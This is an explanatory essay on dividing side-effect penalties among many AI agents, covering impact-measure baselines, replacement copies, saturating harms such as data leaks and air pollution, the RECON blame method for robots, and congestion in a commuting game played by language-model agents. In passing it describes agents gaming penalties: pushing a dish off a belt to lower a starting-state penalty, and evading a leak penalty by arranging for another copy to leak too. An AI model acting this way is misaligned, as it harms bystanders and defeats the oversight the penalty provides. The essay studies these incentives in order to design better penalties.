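*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for a single agent and treats any other agents as part of the environment. These baselines give different penalties when applied to the 100 assistants on the bird site.

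The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. If all 100 assistants began before the evening's traffic, each is penalized for the whole change since then, D(100) − D(0). Each could also lower its penalty by obstructing the other 99. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this incentive in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task has nothing to do with the dish, and it can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Under a starting-state penalty, it pushes the dish off the belt so that the customer can't eat it.

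The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing from the start. The other 99 assistants still visit the site in that world, so the penalty is the agent's marginal effect, as long as the others don't react to its absence. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) explains that a baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. This makes sense for one agent among people going about their business. But when 100 assistants crash the site, the baseline can filter out the entire crash for each of them, because the other 99 would have caused it anyway.

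The stepwise-inaction baseline replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing. If the assistants arrive one at a time and the comparison is made right after each one acts, the jth assistant's penalty is D(j) − D(j−1). These are the penalties in order of arrival, and they sum to the total damage.

However, an immediate comparison misses delayed harm. In Vika's example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The usual fix is to predict how both worlds would develop if the agent did nothing more in either. If those predictions include the assistants that arrive later, the penalty moves back towards the marginal effect. On the step curve, the 60th assistant's penalty is 100 if the comparison is made right after its visit. If the comparison uses the predicted state at the end of the evening, the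 penalty is zero, because the 61st assistant would have crashed the site instead. Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives less weight to the more distant future, so its penalty would fall between the two.

Removing an agent late can also leave its influence behind. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that biased agents in a simulated hiring task kept influencing the group long after they were removed. If the comparison started from the latest step, most of that influence would be present both with and without the biased agent, so the agent would be penalized for little of it.

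Krakovna later moved away from the stepwise baseline. She told the AI safety podcast AXRP that an agent should have a reason to undo its own delayed effects, and that something closer to the original inaction baseline would probably be better. Her argument was about single agents. When many agents act in turn, the penalties under the stepwise baseline add up to the total damage. Moving back toward the inaction baseline would instead penalize each agent for its marginal effect, and marginal effects usually don't add up to the total.

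### When another agent takes the empty place

The comparison so far assumes that the other 99 assistants behave the same whether or not the missing one is there, but they might not. For example, if the site admits 100 assistants at a time and more are waiting, the next in the queue takes any free place. The damage is then D(100) with or without a particular assistant, so its measured impact is zero on every curve, including the n² curve, where marginal impacts would otherwise overcount the damage.

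If a replacement turns up with probability r, the expected penalty is

(1 − r) × [D(N) − D(N−1)]

and the penalties sum to (1 − r) times the elasticity times the damage. On the n² curve the elasticity is 1.99 at 100 agents, so the penalties match the damage when r is just under one half. When r is 0.8, they sum to only about 40. On the square-root curve they sum to about 10.

Removing one assistant can also reduce how many others visit. If one assistant posts a link that brings nine more, the site would have had 90 visitors without it instead of 100, so its penalty on the n² curve is 100 − 81 = 19. The nine that followed the link still receive a penalty of 1.99 each, so some of the damage is counted twice.

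Armstrong and Levinstein noticed the replacement problem for a single AI. They concede in a footnote that if the switch-on signal never arrived, people would probably try again. If the second attempt switches on an identical AI, the worlds with and without the signal are almost the same, and the penalty R stays near zero even if that AI would cause a catastrophe. They suggest making the AI disregard such attempts, but leave the details for elsewhere.

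Whether to include replacements depends on what the comparison is for. If the volunteer wants to know how much good it would do to block one particular assistant, the comparison should include them, and it may well show that blocking the assistant would do no good. A designer who is choosing how all the assistants behave has little reason to include them. The next assistant in the queue is often a copy of the one that left, with the same policy, so a change that kept the first away would usually keep the second away too.

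### Treating all copies as one decision

When copies share a policy, the company that runs them normally can't change what one copy does in a given situation without changing every other copy that faces it. The exceptions are giving the copies different instructions or having them choose at random. Otherwise, the company can't have one assistant stay away while 99 identical ones visit. It can choose whether assistants open the site when someone asks about the bird, and that choice makes a difference of D(100) − D(0) = 100. On the step curve, this difference includes the crash, although the marginal effect and the effect when alone are both zero.

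Agents that are not exact copies may also act alike. Ganesh and colleagues found that agents working together on code, hiring decisions and peer reviews converged on similar behaviour, and that mixing different models or adding randomness did not reduce the resulting risks. The bird-site assistants never talk to each other, so this finding only indirectly supports treating them as one, and their shared policy is the stronger reason to do so. Even exact copies do not all change together if their situations differ. For example, an assistant looking up train times would not have visited the site anyway.

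The obvious objection is that each copy is now penalized for all the damage. A hundred penalties of 100 sum to 10,000, a hundred times the damage. If each visit is worth 2 to a user, 100 visits are worth 200 and do 100 in damage, so the visits are worthwhile on balance. But every copy will stay away, because each weighs its own user's 2 against a penalty of 100.

The objection is right about the penalties, but the error comes from weighing one user's benefit against everyone's damage. If all copies change together, so do their benefits, and the comparison is 200 against 100. Anyone who turns this comparison into a penalty has to avoid counting the total once per copy.

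The comparison also covers only two options, all or none. Training usually adjusts a policy in small steps, for example by lowering the chance that an assistant visits from 100% to 99%. On the n² curve, this change reduces the expected damage by about 2, which is close to one percent of 199, the sum of the marginal effects, and much less than the 100 that the all-or-none comparison gives. On the step curve, it prevents almost no damage, because about 99 assistants still arrive. Marginal effects therefore matter even for identical copies when the choice is how often they should visit.

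Charging each policy once, instead of charging each copy, gives the exact total if one policy controls the whole crowd. If one company runs 60 of the assistants and another runs 40, the difference each company makes depends on the other, and the miscounts return on a smaller scale. On the n² curve, the larger company's charge is 100 − 16 = 84 and the smaller company's is 100 − 36 = 64, which sum to 148. On the square-root curve, the two charges sum to about 59. On the step curve, the larger company is charged 100 and the smaller one nothing, because the larger company's 60 assistants are enough to crash the site. If the companies ran 50 assistants each, each would be charged 100 for the same crash.

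## Saturating and overdetermined harm

The company that runs 40 assistants pays no penalty on the step curve because the harm would have levelled off even without them. Where any damage curve is flat, another agent adds little or no harm, so marginal penalties undercount the damage.

### Why harm levels off

A victim can suffer only so much of one kind of harm. If 5,000 people want to see pictures of the bird this evening, the assistants can keep away at most 5,000, however many assistants there are.

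A resource can also run out. Suppose each assistant uses one thousandth of the volunteer's monthly traffic allowance, and the hosting company suspends the site when nothing is left. If each thousandth counts as one unit of damage, total damage rises steadily to 1,000 and stops. With exactly 1,000 assistants, each has a marginal effect of 1, so the total penalty matches the damage. With one more assistant, every marginal effect drops to zero, because the other 1,000 would use up the allowance anyway. The total penalty falls from 1,000 to zero while the damage stays the same.

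Leaked information gives a smoother curve, since nobody can learn the same secret twice. Suppose 1,000 egg collectors would like to know where a rare bird nests, and each assistant that repeats the location reaches a random 5% of them. A collector has a 0.95 chance of missing any one assistant's message and a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing all n, so the average number who find out is

D(n) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

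| Assistants | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors who find out | 50 | 401 | 642 | 923 | 994 |
| Marginal effect | 50 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Sum of penalties | 50 | 315 | 377 | 202 | 31 |
| Penalties as a share of damage | 100% | 79% | 59% | 22% | 3% |

The share falls this fast because an assistant's marginal effect is the number of collectors who heard from it and from no other assistant. The penalties therefore add up to the number of collectors who heard from exactly one assistant. With 100 assistants, 994 collectors find out, but 963 of them hear from at least two assistants, so no penalty includes them. The penalties add up this way for any pattern of overlap, random or not.

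The total penalties also peak at about 20 assistants and then shrink as the leak gets worse, so a designer who watched only that total would think the problem was going away.

Sometimes a measure of harm levels off while the damage keeps growing. The number of people who can't load the page stops rising once it includes the whole audience, but more assistants might still keep the site down for longer. Counting hours of lost service would capture that added damage. Before treating a harm as saturated, a designer needs to check whether the extra agents are doing damage that the chosen measure leaves out.

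### Fifty copies and one private record

Harm is overdetermined if it would still occur in full if any single agent were removed. On a damage curve, this is the part where D(N) = D(N−1). Suppose a clinic uses 50 copies of an assistant to write routine letters. All 50 write to the same patient's employer about different matters, and because of a shared flaw, every letter mentions the patient's test result. The first letter does all the harm, so the damage is 100 after one letter and still 100 after fifty.

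If only one copy leaks the result, its marginal effect is 100, which is correct. If two copies leak it, each has a marginal effect of zero, because the employer would have learned the result from the other letter, so neither is penalized. An agent that stands to gain from a leak could therefore evade the penalty by arranging for another copy to leak the same thing.

In practice, an agent may not know what the others will do. If each of the other 49 copies leaks the result with probability p, independently of the rest, a copy that leaks it can expect a penalty of

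100 × (1 − p)⁴⁹

This is 95 when p is 0.1%, 61 when p is 1%, and 0.6 when p is 10%. A marginal penalty therefore works well against rare, independent mistakes. It fails against a flaw that most copies share, which is a much more likely reason for 50 copies to leak the same record. Once they all leak it, no copy can lower its penalty by stopping first.

Any test of responsibility that removes one agent at a time has this problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts with such a test, based on how the outcome would change if one agent had acted differently. But it then divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over many possible groups.

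### Robots in a narrow corridor

Many harms keep growing, but more and more slowly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume a harm of this kind in their method for dividing a joint penalty among robots, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. In one of their examples, warehouse robots fetch shelves and carry them to a counter. Each robot plans its own route and does its own job well, but when several carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor, human workers can't get past.

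The method, called RECON, has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best plan for its own task.
2. A central monitor estimates the joint penalty for the side effects of all the plans together.
3. The monitor divides this penalty among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first priority and its share of the penalty as the second.

The joint penalty corresponds to the damage D(n). For each feature that matters, such as carrying a large shelf in a particular corridor, the monitor counts the robots that have the feature, N, and adds

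β × log(αN + 1)

where β sets how serious the side effect is and α sets how strongly it responds to more robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose a logarithm because some harms level off. In their example, there may be no significant difference between 10 robots blocking a corridor and 11.

With α and β both set to 1 and natural logarithms, the damage is ln(n + 1).

| Robots in the corridor | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 100 |
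|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0.69 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 3.26 | 4.62 |
| Average share | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| Marginal effect | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Sum of marginal effects | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Sum as a share of damage | 100% | 74% | 40% | 39% | 30% | 22% |

With ten robots, the average share is 0.24 and the marginal effect is 0.095, so ten marginal penalties cover about 40% of the damage. An eleventh robot raises the damage by less than 4%. The robots' marginal effects always add up to less than 1, because N × ln(1 + 1/N) is below 1 for any number of robots N.

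Damage on a logarithmic curve has no upper limit. Each doubling of a large group adds about 0.69, whether the group grows from 100 robots to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. A completely blocked corridor can't become any more blocked, so a curve with a ceiling would fit the example better. It would also produce a larger undercount.

### How RECON divides the blame

RECON doesn't charge each robot its marginal effect. It first works out how much of the joint penalty each robot could have avoided. To do this, it changes only the features that the robot controls and that affect the harm. For a robot in the corridor, it might imagine a smaller shelf, or none, while the robot's position and everything the other robots do stay the same. Write R for the actual joint penalty and Δᵢ for R minus the lowest joint penalty among these alternatives for robot i. RECON then computes

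bᵢ = ½ × (R* + ε + Δᵢ)

blame of robot i = R × bᵢ / (sum of all the b's)

Here R* is the highest joint penalty possible in any situation, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.0001 in the experiments. The second line makes the blame add up to R, whatever the shape of the damage curve. The factor of ½ cancels out.

The constant R* pulls the blame towards equal shares. Suppose nine robots in the corridor carry large shelves and a tenth carries nothing. The joint penalty is ln 10, or 2.30, and the highest possible is ln 11, or 2.40. Each of the nine could have lowered the penalty by 0.105 by carrying nothing. If the tenth robot's only alternative was to pick up a shelf, which would have raised the penalty by 0.095, then its Δ is −0.095. The weights, leaving out the ½ and ε, are

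robot with a shelf: 2.40 + 0.105 = 2.50

robot without a shelf: 2.40 − 0.095 = 2.30

Each robot with a shelf gets a blame of 0.232, and the robot without one gets 0.214. The robot that blocked nobody therefore gets 92% as much blame as each robot that did. More generally, if every robot had at least one alternative that was no worse than what it did, Δ lies between zero and R*, so no robot can get more than about twice the blame of another.

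Rustagi and Saisubramanian include the constant to keep the blame from becoming negative or exceeding the joint penalty, and ε to avoid dividing by zero. The constant also helps when harm is overdetermined. If all 50 of the clinic's assistants leak the test result, every Δ is zero, and dividing the damage in proportion to Δ alone would give 0/0. RECON's formula gives each assistant an equal share of 2. The drawback is that the formula distinguishes poorly between agents that did the harm and agents that were merely present.

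### What the robot experiments tested

The simulations used three small grid worlds. In one, underwater robots collected chemical samples and could damage coral if several carried samples past it together. In another, robots cooked soup near smelly garbage bins. The third was the warehouse. A robot earned 100 points for finishing its task and lost one point for each step. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise took it into a neighbouring square. Each world had five versions, with the coral, bins or corridors in different places.

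Rustagi and Saisubramanian put 25 robots in each simulated world and let between 10% and 100% of them replan, starting with those assigned the most blame. In the underwater world, the joint penalty stopped falling once half of the robots had replanned. If all 25 had been in a single crowded corridor with a logarithmic penalty, the first 12 to leave would have removed only 19% of the penalty, and the other 13 would have removed the rest. The robots were therefore probably spread over several places, with some doing much more of the damage than others.

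Blame assigned from the first round of plans may be wrong for the second, because robots that change their routes can cause new side effects elsewhere. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also trained a model to predict each robot's penalty in new situations. This took more computing time, but the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, up to the 100 robots they tested.

In another test, with two real robots delivering boxes indoors, RECON reduced the rate of side-effect encounters from 40.3% under the robots' original plans to 10.3%. A difference reward, the training signal that compares the group's result with and without one agent's contribution, reduced it only to 38.9%.

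These results are weak evidence that marginal penalties fail when harm levels off, because two robots are too few to show much saturation. On the ln(n + 1) curve, the marginal effects of two robots still add up to 74% of the damage. An undercount of about a quarter is unlikely to explain why the difference reward did almost nothing.

An undercount of that kind would not have changed the robots' plans. Because the task comes first, a robot uses its penalty only to choose among plans that are about equally good for the task. If every penalty were 74% or 40% as large, the ranking of those plans would stay the same. Only a penalty of zero, or a change in the relative sizes of the penalties, could change the choice.

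The experiment also used a modified difference reward. The usual version compares the joint penalty with what it would be if the robot were removed, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian subtracted the highest joint penalty among the robot's alternatives. RECON subtracts the lowest. Suppose the joint penalty is 1.1 when a robot carries a large shelf, 0.9 when it carries a small one and 0.7 when it carries nothing. RECON assigns a robot with the large shelf 0.4, the amount it could have avoided, while the modified difference reward assigns it only 0.2. A robot with the small shelf gets −0.2 under the modified reward, which amounts to a bonus. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe their choice as an aggressive way to assign blame, but with penalties written as positive numbers, it gives the smallest difference available.

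The logarithm also conflicts with Rustagi and Saisubramanian's assumption that a robot acting alone causes no side effects, or negligible ones. On the curve ln(n + 1), the first robot does more damage than any later one, 0.69 out of a total of 2.40 for ten robots. Their test with real robots doesn't fit the assumption either, because the penalty applied when either robot carried a box over a marked spot, regardless of what the other did.

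With two robots, this assumption decides whether marginal penalties are too low or too high. If one robot alone does no harm, removing either one prevents all the damage, so each has a marginal effect equal to the whole damage and the penalties add up to twice the total. The experiment supports RECON as a planning method, at least against the alternatives tested. Isolating saturation would require running the same blame rule with increasing numbers of robots in one corridor, and with penalties large enough to compete with the task.

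### Ozone from traffic and ships

Atmospheric chemists have studied this undercount in much more detail because they want to know how much ozone comes from each source of pollution. Ground-level ozone, which harms people and plants, forms when nitrogen oxides react with organic vapours and other gases in sunlight. These ingredients come from vehicles, ships, factories, forests and lightning. As nitrogen oxides build up, each further tonne tends to produce less ozone, and in very polluted air it can even lower the ozone level.

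Chemists often find the effect of road traffic on ozone by running a model of the atmosphere twice, once with all emissions and once with traffic emissions reduced or removed. The difference is the marginal effect of traffic. Another method, called tagging, labels the molecules from each source and follows them through the reactions. If a molecule from traffic reacts with one from industry to form ozone, each source gets half the credit. The tagged amounts always add up to the total ozone.

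*On the attribution of contributions of atmospheric trace gases to emissions* (Grewe, Tsati and Hoor, 2010) explains the difference with a graph of ozone against emissions. Tagging uses the slope of the line from the origin, which is the average ozone per tonne, while comparing two runs uses the slope of the curve itself.

A test of both methods used two simplified chemical systems that can be solved exactly, with thousands of combinations of concentrations and sources. The result from comparing two runs differed from the tagged result by more than 50% in 0.4% of cases for the system that was closer to linear, and in 35.6% of cases for the system where ozone levels off and then declines.

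Modellers often reduce a source by only 5%, to limit the change in chemistry, and multiply the resulting difference by 20. Grewe and colleagues found that this almost eliminates the error in the nearly linear system but helps much less in the other one, where the slope differs from the average even when a small cut measures it accurately. Using earlier results for the global atmosphere, they estimate that comparing two runs understates the ozone from emissions in the lower atmosphere by about 5 to 25%.

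The gap can be much wider in some places. Mertens, Grewe and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the contribution of land transport and shipping emissions to tropospheric ozone*, ran a global model for 2006 to 2010 with all emissions, then again with 5% less pollution from land transport. In most regions, the scaled-up difference between the two runs was 40 to 80% lower than the tagged contribution. Near the most polluted areas, in North America, Europe and South-East Asia, it was up to four times smaller.

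| Ozone from land transport near the ground in July | Tagging | 5% cut, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 6 to 19% | 1 to 12% |
| Europe | 8 to 18% | −3 to 9% |
| South-East Asia | 5 to 16% | −2 to 12% |

The negative numbers mean that less traffic would have led to slightly more ozone in some places. A penalty equal to the marginal effect would pay drivers there to pollute, even though their emissions contribute to the high ozone levels.

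The choice of method also affects climate estimates. Using tagging, Mertens and colleagues estimated the warming effect of ozone at 92 milliwatts per square metre for land transport and 62 for shipping. Earlier estimates, which compared two model runs, were only slightly more than half as large.

Both papers conclude that the methods serve different purposes. Comparing two runs is right for estimating what a cut in traffic would achieve, while tagging is right for dividing up the ozone already there. Grewe and colleagues go further and call the tagged amounts the true contributions. That is harder to defend, because the equal split between two reacting molecules is a convention, and other splits would also add up to the total.

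Mertens and colleagues recommend using the methods together, because cutting emissions from one source changes how much ozone the others produce. When traffic emissions fall, each tonne still emitted by other sources can produce more ozone than before, which offsets part of the cut. The square-root curve behaves the same way. If 50 of the 100 assistants that repeat a nest's location stop, the damage falls by only 29, and it falls by another 71 if the other 50 also stop.

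### Fine particles and early deaths

Fine particles are specks of soot, dust and other matter less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. They raise the risk of death, especially from heart disease. At the levels common in North America and Western Europe, roughly 5 to 30 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the risk rises almost in a straight line, by about 6% for every 10 micrograms. Evidence that includes second-hand smoke and smoking, where people inhale far more particles, suggests that the risk rises more slowly at high levels. Many cities in India and China have had annual averages near or above 100 micrograms.

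Household burning of wood, dung and other fuels in India shows how large the resulting undercount can be. It accounts for an estimated 52% of people's exposure to fine outdoor particles, so its proportional share of the deaths from this pollution is about 511,000 a year. But if only the household smoke disappeared, annual deaths would fall by just 256,000 or so, because the remaining pollution would still be high enough to do much of the same damage. These figures come from models and have wide margins of error (340,000 to 697,000 for the share and 162,000 to 340,000 for the reduction).

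A partial cleanup can therefore be disappointing. In one set of projections for Indian homes switching from solid fuels to bottled gas, the country loses an estimated 75% of the health benefit if half of the original solid fuel users keep burning some of it alongside the gas. The flattening curve probably explains only part of this loss, since people also breathe smoke directly from their own stoves.

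The shape of the curve also affects who benefits. If the risk flattens at high levels, removing one microgram saves more lives per person where the air is clean than where it is dirty. A policy based only on this difference would make the cleanest places cleaner and do little for people in the dirtiest. Impact penalties can create a similar problem. On the square-root curve, an assistant that repeats the location of a nest after 99 others have done so receives a penalty of 0.50, and would receive 10 for revealing a new nest. This rightly steers agents away from new victims, but it gives almost no further protection to the bird they have already harmed.

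For air pollution, the unfairness may be smaller than the shape of the curve would lead us to expect. In simulations based on part of the American Midwest, the policy with the greatest net benefit reduced inequality in exposure about as much with a flattening curve as with a straight one. Particles drift a long way, so cutting pollution in a clean area also helps dirtier areas nearby. Preventing a data leak or a website crash doesn't help other victims in this way.

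Marginal harm can still be large in absolute terms where the curve is flatter. The lives saved by a cut in pollution depend on the slope of the curve, the number of people who breathe the air and how likely they were to die anyway. Adding equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke of 72 Indian coal plants would cost about $100,000 for each life saved, which compares well with many estimates of what people there would pay to reduce their risk of death. An analysis of the same equipment at 29 sites in China found that the benefits exceeded the costs in the most populous region but were less than half the costs in the most thinly populated ones.

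## Congestion

On a busy road or server, each additional user usually adds more delay than the average user suffers. Marginal penalties then add up to more than the total damage, whereas they add up to less when harm levels off.

### Why one more user adds more than the average delay

Suppose the volunteer's server answers one request per second, and 100 assistants each send a request at the same moment. The server answers them in random order. In any pair of requests, the one answered first makes the other wait one second longer. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n requests, so the total wait is n(n−1)/2 seconds. For 100 requests, that is 4,950 seconds, or an average of 49.5 seconds per request.

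If one assistant sends no request, the 99 pairs that include it disappear and total waiting falls by 99 seconds, exactly twice the average share. On average, half of this would have been the assistant's own waiting and half waiting it caused others. The split depends on the assistant's place in the queue, but the total is always 99 seconds. The first request doesn't wait but delays 99 others by one second each, while the last waits 99 seconds and delays nobody.

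The same reasoning works for any resource that slows down as it fills. In the earlier formula for a rising average, A(N) is now the delay per user:

marginal effect = A(N) + (N−1)·[A(N) − A(N−1)]

The first term is the delay the newcomer suffers. The second is the extra delay the newcomer causes the other N−1 users, which is positive whenever one more user slows the others.

### The road-delay formula

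On roads the gap can be much wider. Planners and researchers often estimate travel times with a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in 1964:

t = t₀(1 + 0.15(v/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, v is the traffic flow in vehicles per hour and c is the road's capacity. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) gives 0.15 and 4 as the commonly used values. The delay per vehicle is the part of t above t₀, and multiplying it by the flow gives the total delay:

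delay per vehicle = 0.15·t₀·(v/c)⁴

D(v) = 0.15·t₀·v⁵/c⁴

slope of D = 5 × 0.15·t₀·(v/c)⁴ = 5 × delay per vehicle

One more vehicle therefore adds five times the average delay. It suffers one fifth of that addition and imposes four fifths on everyone else. For a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road, the formula gives these delays in minutes:

| Flow as a share of capacity | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
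|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the extra vehicle | 0.2 | 3 | 15 | 48 |
| Delay it imposes on others | 0.8 | 12 | 61 | 192 |
| Total delay it adds | 0.9 | 15 | 76 | 240 |

This is a power curve with k = 5, so the marginal penalties add up to about five times the total delay. For 1,000 vehicles, the effects each vehicle would have alone add up to a trillionth of the total delay.

The factor of five applies only to delay. *Learning the optimally coordinated routes from the statistical mechanics of polymers* (2019) multiplies flow by full travel time, which includes the 20 minutes a driver would spend on an empty road. At full capacity, one more vehicle adds 35 minutes to this product, only about 1.5 times the average trip of 23 minutes. But the 20 minutes don't belong in D because they harm nobody else.

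The factor of five is also less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on an exponent of 4. An exponent of 1 or 2 would give a factor of 2 or 3. A comparison in *Innovations in Travel Demand Modeling, Volume 2* found that the ratio of volume to capacity explained only about 30% of the variation in speeds on city streets, where the timing of traffic signals also matters. At volumes below capacity, several differently shaped equations fitted the data about equally well. All of these exponents give an overcount, but observations on quiet roads can't establish which exponent is right, and so how large the overcount is.

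### Delay an agent bears and delay it imposes

A driver deciding whether to take the busy road already counts their own 3 minutes of delay but has no reason to count the 12 minutes the trip adds for other people, so a penalty only needs to cover those 12. If the penalty equaled the full marginal effect of 15 minutes, the driver would face the equivalent of 18 minutes of delay for a trip that adds only 15 in total. Under the road formula, penalties for imposed delay alone still add up to four times the total delay. Whether they lead to the right amount of traffic depends on drivers' incentives.

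An AI agent's objective may have no term for time, in which case the agent ignores its own delay as well as everyone else's. The designer then needs to know whether the agent's own delay harms anyone else. The penalty should include that delay when a user is waiting for an answer, but not when the agent is compiling a report overnight, because then the delay harms nobody.

Excluding the agents' own delays can change the shape of the curve. Suppose ten people open the bird site at the same moment as the 100 assistants. Each assistant has an even chance of being ahead of each person in the queue, so it adds half a second to each person's expected wait, or 5 seconds across the ten people, however many other assistants are there. Together, the assistants delay people by 500 seconds, which equals the sum of their marginal effects. In this queue, all of the overcount came from assistants delaying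 one another.

The road formula doesn't simplify in this way, because an extra car slows each person more when the road is fuller. If some cars carried people and the rest were empty robot taxis, the taxis' marginal effects would add up to between one and four times the delay they together cause people. The ratio would be near one with a few taxis and near four if taxis greatly outnumbered the other cars.

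### Fifty agents and two roads

Agents that share a resource also have to guess what the others will do, and copies of one model tend to guess alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies this with a commuting game. Every morning, each of N commuters picks one of two identical roads. A road with n commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if the commuters split evenly and 100 if they all pick the same road.

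The main experiment used 50 agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times for the past five days, and the day's traffic message. It was also instructed to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues tried four versions of the message, with ten runs of 60 days each.

| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
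|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | Nearly all of them changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | Many changed roads, but the splits were less extreme |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min | They stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | About 96% used one road and stayed on it |

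With the warning, most agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. Few did, so the next day's message named the same nearly empty road and carried the same warning. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model reached its choice, but adding the warning lengthened the average trip by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten paired runs. When the researchers continued the ten runs to day 100, none of the groups got out of this pattern.

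### One agent leaves the crowded road

A typical bad day had 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other. If one agent had switched, the travel times would have changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded road | 47 agents × 95.2 min | 46 agents × 93.6 min |
| Other road | 3 agents × 24.8 min | 4 agents × 26.4 min |
| Total | 4,548.8 min | 4,411.2 min |

Switching cuts the agent's own trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4, a saving of 68.8. The 46 agents it leaves behind each save 1.6 minutes, or 73.6 in total, and the three it joins each lose 1.6, or 4.8. The others gain a net 68.8 minutes, so total time falls by 137.6. The agent's gain equals the others' net gain because delay in this game rises linearly with the number of cars. Under the road formula, the others' share would usually be larger.

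A penalty for the delay an agent imposes on others would be 73.6 minutes on the crowded road and 4.8 on the other one. This would double the benefit of switching, from 68.8 minutes to 137.6. But the agents were already passing up a saving of 68.8 minutes a day, and only about 7% of them changed roads on a given morning, so a correctly sized penalty might not have moved them either. The study didn't test a penalty. When it added yesterday's travel times to the tip and warning, which made the delay on the crowded road plain, the average trip fell only from 95 minutes to 86. A penalty applied during training might work better than one stated in a message, because it could change how the model responds to every such message.

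The agents missed the even split because they all made the same wrong prediction, not because there was no penalty. With 25 agents on each road, each agent's penalty would be 38.4 minutes on either road, and none could shorten its trip by switching. The even split is therefore stable without a penalty, and it is also best for the group.

The gain of 137.6 minutes also depends on the other 49 agents staying where they are. If all 47 copies on the crowded road made the same calculation and moved, all 50 would be on the other road, and total time would rise to 5,000 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues saw something close to this when they replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31 of some runs. That day, 96 to 100% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. Travel times later fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

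Copies do better if something makes them act differently. If 50 commuters each chose by coin toss, their trips would average 60.8 minutes, shorter than with any of the four messages. Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20, each agent got either the warning or travel times, and the average trip took 71 minutes when none were warned, 65 when five were and 95 when all 20 were.

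The result depends on the model. The warning added about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road the way GPT-5.4 mini did. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced its average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70 or 75, depending on the setting. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes, so more reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem. All the prompts asked agents to think about other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

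### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in groups of 20 for 40 days, with a bonus for short trips. The people's trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they received travel times and 61.8 minutes when they received the tip and warning. Trips by GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

The people may have done so well because they differed from one another. Some usually took the road that had been less crowded and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced out. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 11 of 120 people.

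Another 240 people then played in mixed groups, all with the tip and warning. They knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| AI agents in a group of 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip for everyone | 61.3 min | 61.9 min | 71.0 min |
| Average trip for people | 61.3 min | 57.2 min | 43.5 min |
| Average trip for AI agents | 61.2 min | 66.5 min | 80.2 min |

With 15 agents in the group, people chose the road the agents avoided 91% of the time. That brought the average well below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but nearly all of the remaining delay fell on the agents. If the agents were commuting for clients, the clients would arrive late, and a charge for imposed delay would add to their burden. With all 15 agents on one road and all five people on the other, the charge would be 56 minutes for each agent and 16 for each person.

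The mixed groups are weaker evidence than the all-agent runs because the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first. The number of agents in a group was therefore linked to when its players signed up. Still, the split became more uneven as agents replaced people in each of the eight sets of groups.

### AI traffic on public websites

Services rarely publish the figures needed to work out the damage curve. To show that damage per user is rising, data would have to give the damage at two or more levels of load with capacity unchanged, and most figures on AI traffic give only the load. For example, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion a week by March 2026. Delay in the road formula depends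 on v/c, so if computing capacity had also grown 68-fold, each request would wait no longer than before.

Bots have also increased the load on Wikipedia and its sister projects. According to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs them, bandwidth use has risen 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. A cache, which stores ready-made copies of pages, can often serve requests from people using few resources. Scraper bots account for 65% of the traffic that uses the most resources, according to *Mining the commons*.

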